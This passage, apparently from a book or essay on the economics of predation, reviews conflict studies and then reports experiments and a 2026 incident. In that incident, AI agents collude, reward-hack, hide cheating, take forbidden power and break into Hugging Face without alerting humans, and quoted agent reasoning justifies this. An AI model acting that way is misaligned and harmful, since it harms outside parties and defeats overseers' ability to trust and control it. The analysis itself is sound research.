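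The farm result is less secure than the average effect suggests. The calculation in the right-hand column assumes that the true effect differs from place to place, and estimates both its average and its spread. For farm goods, the average is −0.009 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. If the true effects are normally distributed, as the calculation assumes, a higher farm price would increase conflict in roughly four settings out of ten.

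Some of this variation may fit the theory. One study in the analysis found that higher banana prices made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations, which need fewer workers than small farms. Another found that conflict rose with the price of wheat in Afghanistan, and attributed this to wheat needing relatively little labour there. But researchers can easily decide that a crop needs little labour after seeing that conflict rises with its price. They have rarely run the stricter test of measuring how much labour each crop needs before looking at the conflict data.

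The size of the effect is also uncertain. Blair and colleagues calculate that a near tripling of coffee prices in the 1990s would have reduced attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent. In their 2009 draft, Dube and Vargas estimate that a price fall of about the same proportion raised each kind of violence by less than 10 percent.

Journals might prefer striking results and leave failed tests unpublished. Blair and colleagues included working papers, ran several tests for publication bias, and found none. They also note that a leading journal published a well-known study by Bazzi and Blattman, which found that price shocks had no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts. But these tests check for missing studies, and a researcher's choice of method can also change the answer.

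Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, shows how much one such choice matters, namely how to weight each export when summarising the prices a country faces. He reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, counting a conflict as a civil war if at least 1,000 people died in battle within a year. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights as exports changed, while Ciccone kept them fixed.

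Suppose half of a country's exports are coffee, with a price index of 300, and half are cotton, with an index of 100, so the combined index is 200. If unrest near the plantations cuts coffee to a quarter of exports, an index with updated weights falls to 150, although neither price has changed. The index now partly measures the unrest it is meant to explain. This can hide a real effect or create a false one, depending on which crop the unrest disrupts. Bazzi and Blattman used export shares from two to four years earlier, but political trouble can disrupt trade well before a war starts.

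A rise of one standard deviation in farm prices reduced the risk of a new civil war by about 30 percent when the weights were fixed. When the weights were updated, the estimated effect was generally less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Ciccone's reason for fixing the weights is good regardless of the result. But over fifty years, a country may stop growing a crop that still counts in its fixed-weight index.

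National data can also hide effects, because farmers who stop fighting when prices rise offset food buyers who start. When McGuirk and Burke used national data and only the prices that farmers receive, a one-standard-deviation rise in those prices reduced conflict by 3.6 percent, which could easily be chance. Adding the prices that consumers pay increased the estimated reduction to 7.7 percent, and using small squares of land instead of countries increased it to 17.2 percent.

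### Grievance and weak states

Many political scientists explain civil war by grievances, such as repression or ethnic hatred. A fall in coffee prices could fit that explanation too, because ruined farmers are cheaper to recruit but may also blame the government. Food riots are even harder to interpret, because a crowd may want to punish the government or force it to lower prices. McGuirk and Burke found that higher food prices also increased output conflict outside cities, where there are fewer officials to pressure.

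The Liberian experiment gives better evidence because it measured attitudes as well as behaviour. The programme had little effect on the men's friendships and none on their views of violence or democracy, but they did less illegal work and were less interested in fighting abroad. Their reasons for fighting may have stayed the same, while the pay they would have lost by fighting rose. Grievances may still determine which side people join, or whether there is a rebellion to join, while wages affect how many sign up.

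The evidence fits poorly with another explanation, that low export prices weaken the state so that it can no longer pay soldiers to stop rebels. In Africa, the same rise in food prices reduced battles in farming areas and seems to have increased them elsewhere in the same country. A change in the national government's strength can't easily explain both effects. In Colombia, government attacks rose after both the coffee and the oil shocks, so the army had not simply withdrawn.

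Institutions still affect how people respond to crop prices. McGuirk and Burke compared areas where precolonial political authority reached beyond the village with areas where it did not. Higher crop prices reduced battles by 30 percent in the areas without such authority and by only about 7 percent in the others. If the old institutions still help people settle disputes, low crop prices give groups there less reason to fight than groups elsewhere. But the institutions didn't weaken the effect of prices on looting and riots.

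### Who pays for the fighting

Prices change what people gain from fighting and what they give up for it. The relative strength of the two sides and who pays for the force also matter. *Raid or Trade?* (1994), by Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, examines this in relations between white settlers and Native Americans. Settlers at first often bought land or signed treaties for it, and later took much more of it by force. Anderson and McChesney argue that settlers traded while fighting was expensive for them, and that the growth of a permanent national army shifted the expense to taxpayers elsewhere.

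Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers, who could buy it for 30 or take it by fighting that uses up 50. Buying would leave them with 70 and fighting with 50, so they buy. If the national army bears 40 of the 50, fighting leaves them with 90, so they fight. The country as a whole ends up 20 worse off than if they had bought the land, but the settlers don't bear that loss.

Anderson and McChesney found that battles became more frequent as the army grew. This fits their explanation, but governments also enlarge armies when they expect to fight, and railways, disease and a fast-growing settler population changed the balance of force in the same period. The history illustrates how relative force matters, but it can't isolate the army's effect the way random assignment isolates the effect of training in Liberia.

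### When armed groups tax and when they loot

Olson's stationary bandit takes a regular share because he expects to come back for more. Eastern Congo, where many armed groups live off mining, offers a test. In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra compared what these groups did when the prices of coltan and gold rose. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide, while gold is easy to hide in a pocket.

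When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines, protected them and taxed the ore as it left. They responded to a rise in the gold price by settling instead in the villages where miners spent their earnings, and taxing people there. The rapacity effect therefore depends on how easily a taker can see what there is to take. Higher prices also gave armed groups a reason to stay and organise, not just to loot more, and Sánchez de la Sierra found that people were better off with a stationary bandit from a militia or the army than without one.

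Soeren Henn and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, studied Congolese rebels after a military operation made it impossible for them to go on taxing villages but didn't destroy them. The rebels then plundered the people they had previously taxed. Where the state negotiated with rebels instead, this did not happen, but the negotiations encouraged new rebel groups to form. Thompson's taxation game predicts such plunder when a ruler expects to lose control. The finding also suggests that ending a predator's regular income can be dangerous if the predator is still able to take.

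### Carrying the results over to AI agents

The arithmetic of food prices also applies to an agent that needs computing time. Suppose the price of computing time doubles and the agent's pay in dollars stays the same. An hour of stolen time runs as many programs as before, but each unit of work now buys only half a unit of computing time, so w falls from 1 to 0.5. In the earlier contest with m = 1, the agent would raise its attack from 25 units to about 46 against an owner with a guard of 25. A guard of 100 used to deter it completely, but the agent would now attack with about 41 units. An agent that sells computing time would, like the farmer, earn more from honest work when the price rose.

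The effect of higher pay is harder to apply to AI agents. A Liberian who spends an hour farming can't spend the same hour mining, but an AI agent may be able to run another copy of itself. If there is paid work for only 60 of its 100 units of effort, it gives up no income by using the other 40 to steal, and doubling the pay for the first 60 wouldn't change that. To raise w for the idle units, someone would have to offer more work, or the agent would have to pay for the computing power its extra copies use.

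The size of the effects also can't carry over to AI agents, because it depends on how much people differ. In a village of 1,000, a fall in wages may lead a few people to join an armed group while the rest stay on their farms because of family, conscience or fear. A thousand copies of one model that face the same prices would switch from work to theft at about the same point, so a small change in pay could leave all of them working or send most of them stealing at once. An average response of 15 percent among people is therefore a poor guide to how many of the copies would switch.

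The methods of these studies are easier to reuse than their numbers. Axbard needed satellite data to find months when fishing income was low but the ships pirates could attack stayed the same. A researcher testing AI agents can instead set their reward for work at random, leave the same poorly guarded machines within reach, and count how often the agents use them.

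## Measuring what today's AI agents do

If AI agents respond to incentives as the models predict, they should take more when honest work yields less, when they need more, and when taking is easier or less risky. To test this, a researcher has to change what an agent stands to gain or lose and see whether its behaviour changes too. Counting thefts in a single setting isn't enough, because an agent that always steals may act the same there as one that correctly weighs the gains and risks.

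The experiments below vary conditions such as the supply of resources, the number of players, whether agents know when a game will end and what agents see each other do, but none varies the reward for honest work. Some change only the wording of the instructions. If behaviour changes in those experiments, the payoffs can't be the whole explanation, because they stayed the same.

### Attacking for energy

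In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. An agent gains 50 units by reaching an energy source and dies when its own energy runs out. It can also reproduce, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to stay alive.

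In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. Honest effort brought nothing, so w was zero, and killing the neighbour roughly doubled the time an agent could survive. An agent that cared only about surviving would always attack. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude-3.5-Haiku, gave energy away in 83 percent of trials.

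Every model faced the same payoffs, so these differences must come from the models themselves. Masumori and Ikegami didn't vary the amount of energy within this test. In another simulation, where energy sources grew back, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally, which fits the prediction that scarcity encourages taking. But that simulation also had up to 60 agents and ran longer, for 1,000 steps, so scarcity wasn't the only difference.

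A repeat of the two-agent test added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 percent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 50 percent to zero, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's stayed at 50. (The article's text reports a rise for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but its table of results shows a fall.) The energy at stake was the same, so a utility function over energy alone can't explain the drops. However, all the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. If GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one in six, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time.

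Another test did vary what an agent stood to lose. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to collect treasure to the north. GPT-4o always obeyed when the way was safe, but obeyed in only a third of trials when the way led through poison that would kill it. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro obeyed every time in both cases.

### Taking power from hospitals

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and varied how much they needed. Four agents, all run by the same model, try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses 1 unit of power per turn. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or give power to one another. They can also take 10 units from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The instructions forbid this and warn that it directly harms people. Although the hospitals are imaginary, using the grid is predation in the sense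 used here because the agents gain by taking power that other people need and haven't agreed to give up.

Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations with eleven models. When supply was low, each agent started with 2.5 units less than it needed to survive, and the battery held enough for all four. At medium and high supply, every agent could survive on what it already had. Five models changed how often they took forbidden power as supply changed, but supply made no clear difference for the other six.

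Qwen-2.5-72B's four agents took from the grid 19.7 times per simulation when supply was high and 31.3 times when it was low. The increase fits the theory, but the amounts are too large. At high supply the agents needed nothing, yet they took about 197 units. At low supply, one visit each would have been more than enough. Surviving for 13 turns is a satiable want, like rendering the film, so an agent that worked out its needs would have stopped much sooner. Either these agents wanted power for its own sake or they didn't keep track of how much they needed.

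Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-1.5-8B hardly ever used the grid. But the agents that obeyed the rule against using it survived only about half the time, even though they could all have lived by sharing. Agents of every model gave each other almost no power, and most did not calculate well enough to share.

Changing what the agents were told had a larger effect than changing the supply of power. Mohammadi and Yavari added a system that told agents they felt guilty after they used the grid. At low supply, this cut the Qwen agents' visits to the grid from 31.3 to 6.9, or to 3.9 if the agents also kept a memory of the guilt. That is about one visit per agent, the number each would need if nobody shared. Putting the same moral and emotional instructions in the prompt from the start cut visits only to 20.8, and some of those agents planned to take power first and make amends later.

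### Striking first

An agent may also attack because it expects others to. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested this with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks a peaceful opponent, second best if both stay peaceful, third best if both attack, and worst if it stays peaceful while the other side attacks. Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AI has the same ranking. Agents in Chupilkin's game own nothing, so an attack is a first strike rather than predation.

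All the games could last up to ten periods, but only the agents in one version knew this. Each model played 20 games of each version.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 27 |
| Three players, length unknown | 65 of 80 (81%) | 59 | 51 |
| Two players, known to last ten periods | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 52 |
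| Two players who can send messages, length unknown | 34 of 80 (43%) | 33 | 7 |

Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. Many agents reasoned backwards from the tenth period and concluded that they should attack at once. Sonnet never went to war in the basic version but did in every game with a known end. People did better in Lacomba and colleagues' ten-round game, where some pairs made a lasting peace, although a fight didn't end that game. The AI agents seem to have lost the gains from peace by reasoning exactly about the last round, as the theory predicts for selfish players.

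Messages made peace more common, as they do among people. Some GPT-5 agents proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it one period ahead. The increase in peace came entirely from fewer mutual attacks, which fell from 27 to 7. One-sided attacks went from 25 to 27, so messages did not protect a peaceful agent from an opponent that had decided to attack.

Adding a third player makes war more likely even if no player becomes more aggressive, because there is one more player who might attack. GPT-5 Mini went to war in 75 percent of two-player games, the rate expected if each player independently attacked half the time. Three such players would go to war in 87.5 percent of games. The actual figure was 95 percent, so the extra player alone may account for more than half of the increase. Sonnet gives clearer evidence that a third player changes behaviour. It never attacked in the basic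 two-player game, but 30 percent of its three-player games ended in war.

Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without assigning them numerical values, and used the same ranking throughout. The experiment therefore shows that these models respond to the structure of a game, but not how much more valuable peace would have to be before GPT-5 stopped attacking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private records before the company shut them out on 13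 July. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it didn't intend to release.

OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, later examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The table gives the reasons they detected for 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, some of which may have had several.

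| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To restart the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Much of this fits the economic models. An agent with an impossible task gains nothing from honest work, so w is zero, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The test included these tasks by accident, which made w vary between agents. Comparing how often agents with possible and impossible tasks turned to cheating could estimate the effect of honest earnings, much as Axbard's study of fishing conditions did for piracy.

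The agents were also trying to avoid a penalty. Within hours, they had worked out the answers the test required, but they believed the scorer would disqualify anyone who had got them in a forbidden way. They therefore looked for ways to disguise what they had done, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Their mistaken belief led them to hide their cheating and attack an outside company, an extreme case of the incentive that Becker saw in rich offenders.

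Some agents clearly weighed risks against benefits. One considered interfering with its own scoring, put the chance that this would help at less than 5 percent and the risk of spoiling its run at perhaps more than 20 percent, and decided against it. Another believed the scorer would reject it anyway, so it agreed to sacrifice the rest of its run to gather information for the others, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Like the agent that needs 120 units and can't earn them honestly, agents that expected to fail took risks that agents with a good chance of passing had reason to avoid.

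Such sacrifices make sense if an agent values the other agents' passes as well as its own. Suppose an agent gives up a 5 percent chance of passing to gather information that raises the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the group gains one pass and loses a twentieth of one. Wijk and colleagues often found such concern for "peers" in the transcripts, and they saw little sign of agents leaving the shared work to others. Economic models that treat each copy as a separate selfish agent would underestimate how well these agents worked together.

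Other behaviour looks less calculated. Many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and only hoped to find something interesting. Participation rose from about 20 to more than 90 percent of active agents within hours of one agent showing that it could get in. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint, but none of them alerted a human. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data.

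The attack meets the definition of predation. Hugging Face hadn't consented, and the agents would have gained nothing from it if they hadn't expected the company to hold something useful. Unlike taking grain or computing time, copying data leaves the owner with the original, but the owner loses control over who else has it. The agents also ran code on machines that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. This is close to the running example, except that the agents wanted the machines mainly for easier internet access, not computing time.

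The findings about motives call for caution. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and could remove material from their report. The researchers couldn't run the main model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They also didn't have time to check the classification in the table carefully. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers on the forum LessWrong objected that such an inquiry was too narrow and not truly independent. Outsiders have no better evidence, however, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

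The case of ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for its training, also meets the definition. ROME needed those processors to mine, and they belonged to its developers, who hadn't consented. The team explains the mining as a side effect of training, which tells us little about incentives. Nobody changed what ROME could gain from honest work to see whether it would mine less. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. To learn how often agents take things, or when they do it, someone would also have to count the times they could have done so and didn't.

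### Copying or calculating

The agent that continued because its peers were doing it may have been imitating them, or may have taken their activity as a sign that the attack was worthwhile. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tried to separate such explanations in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating here is a way to gain by breaking a rule, but it isn't predation because it takes nobody's goods.

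Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a dishonest submission marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

A calculating agent might do the same, because an accepted cheat is evidence that cheating works. Vaid also found that agents would cheat without an example to copy. After reading one sentence explaining that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that didn't see the sentence. That looks like a response to an expected reward, although the agents may have read the sentence as permission.

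Calculation explains the agents' response to punishment less well. Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, still far above the 4 percent among agents who had seen only honest work. In Becker's model, news of a punished cheat should make others less willing to cheat than no news at all, but here it made them more willing. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of them cheated anyway.

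The record may also have taught agents how to cheat. Every honest program failed, so a teammate's cheat was the only working code they saw. Vaid tested this by showing a cheat to agents working alone, without saying where it came from. Cheating rose from 4 to 12 of 60 agents, a much smaller increase than in teams. Telling them that the code came from an accepted teammate made no further difference, so it isn't clear which part of working in a team matters most.

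Copying can make a small tendency to cheat much more dangerous. If each agent has a 7 percent chance of cheating unprompted, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one agent in a team of 16 will cheat. If the system accepts any such cheating and 94 percent of the agents who see it then cheat too, about 65 percent of agents will cheat in the next round on average, compared with the 7 percent a developer would expect from testing agents one at a time.

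Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission carried an "accepted" label. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. When honest agents issued warnings, the share stayed at 12 percent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

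Warnings work best if they come early, before the record marks a cheat as accepted. After a teammate's warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record had no such mark, compared with 82 percent when it did. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat lasted into a new problem within the same conversation, where 70 percent of agents cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The effect almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Restarting agents may therefore do more to stop cheating from spreading than publicly punishing one of them.

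These results make imitation a plausible cause of the rush to attack Hugging Face, but they don't prove it. The agent that got in gave the others an example to follow and also showed them that an attack could succeed. Either could explain why so many joined.

### Role-play, wording and awareness of the test

A language model may attack in a simulation because attacking fits the story. Some agents in the energy simulation apologised as they attacked a neighbour, as a character in survival fiction might. GPT-4o attacked less often when the prompt called the simulation a game, and Masumori and Ikegami argue that this is because its aggression elsewhere reflects a genuine survival instinct. But calling it a game could equally have given the model a different role to play. The wording would matter under either explanation, so the experiment can't show which is right.

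The exact rates are hard to use because they are sensitive to wording. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases, but one sentence about a game seems to have greatly changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable because the rest of the wording stays the same across conditions. In Chupilkin's experiment, a third player and a known ending made war more common for all four models, although the models differed widely in how often they attacked. Testing the same change in payoffs under many different descriptions would show whether a result depends on one particular description.

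The models can probably also tell that these simulations are tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that treats the hospitals as fiction will look more dangerous than it is. The second possibility is only partly reassuring, because an agent that knows it is in a test can still do harm if it has access to real systems. The Hugging Face agents knew that they were in a test and planned around its scorer. They also knew that Hugging Face was real, since one of them noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server.

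An agent's written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to why it acted. Chupilkin warns against treating it as a direct view of a model's thinking, and Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only a label than on the reasons agents gave. The evidence for the Hugging Face agents' reported motives comes mostly from such reasoning, so those motives are less certain than the record of what the agents did.

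Results for one model may not apply to its successors. Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in the 2025 simulations, so anyone using those attack rates should first repeat the simulations with current models. Vaid's tests included newer models, which differed as widely as the older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of cheating from 17 to 58 percent. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model's behavior can also depend on the setting. GPT-4.1 never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test, but in Vaid's teams a single accepted cheat raised its rate of cheating from 9 to 86 percent.

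An experiment could separate calculation from imitation by varying both the payoff and the example. Suppose agents can earn 100 units of computing time by working, or give up 10 of those units to take some from another owner. Half of them know that taking yields 40 units, which would leave them with 130. The other half know that it yields only 5, which would leave them with 95. Within each half, some agents first see another agent take computing time, and the rest see only honest work. Calculating agents would take when it yields 40 and work when it yields 5, whatever they had seen. Imitators would take after seeing another agent do it, even when that left them with less.
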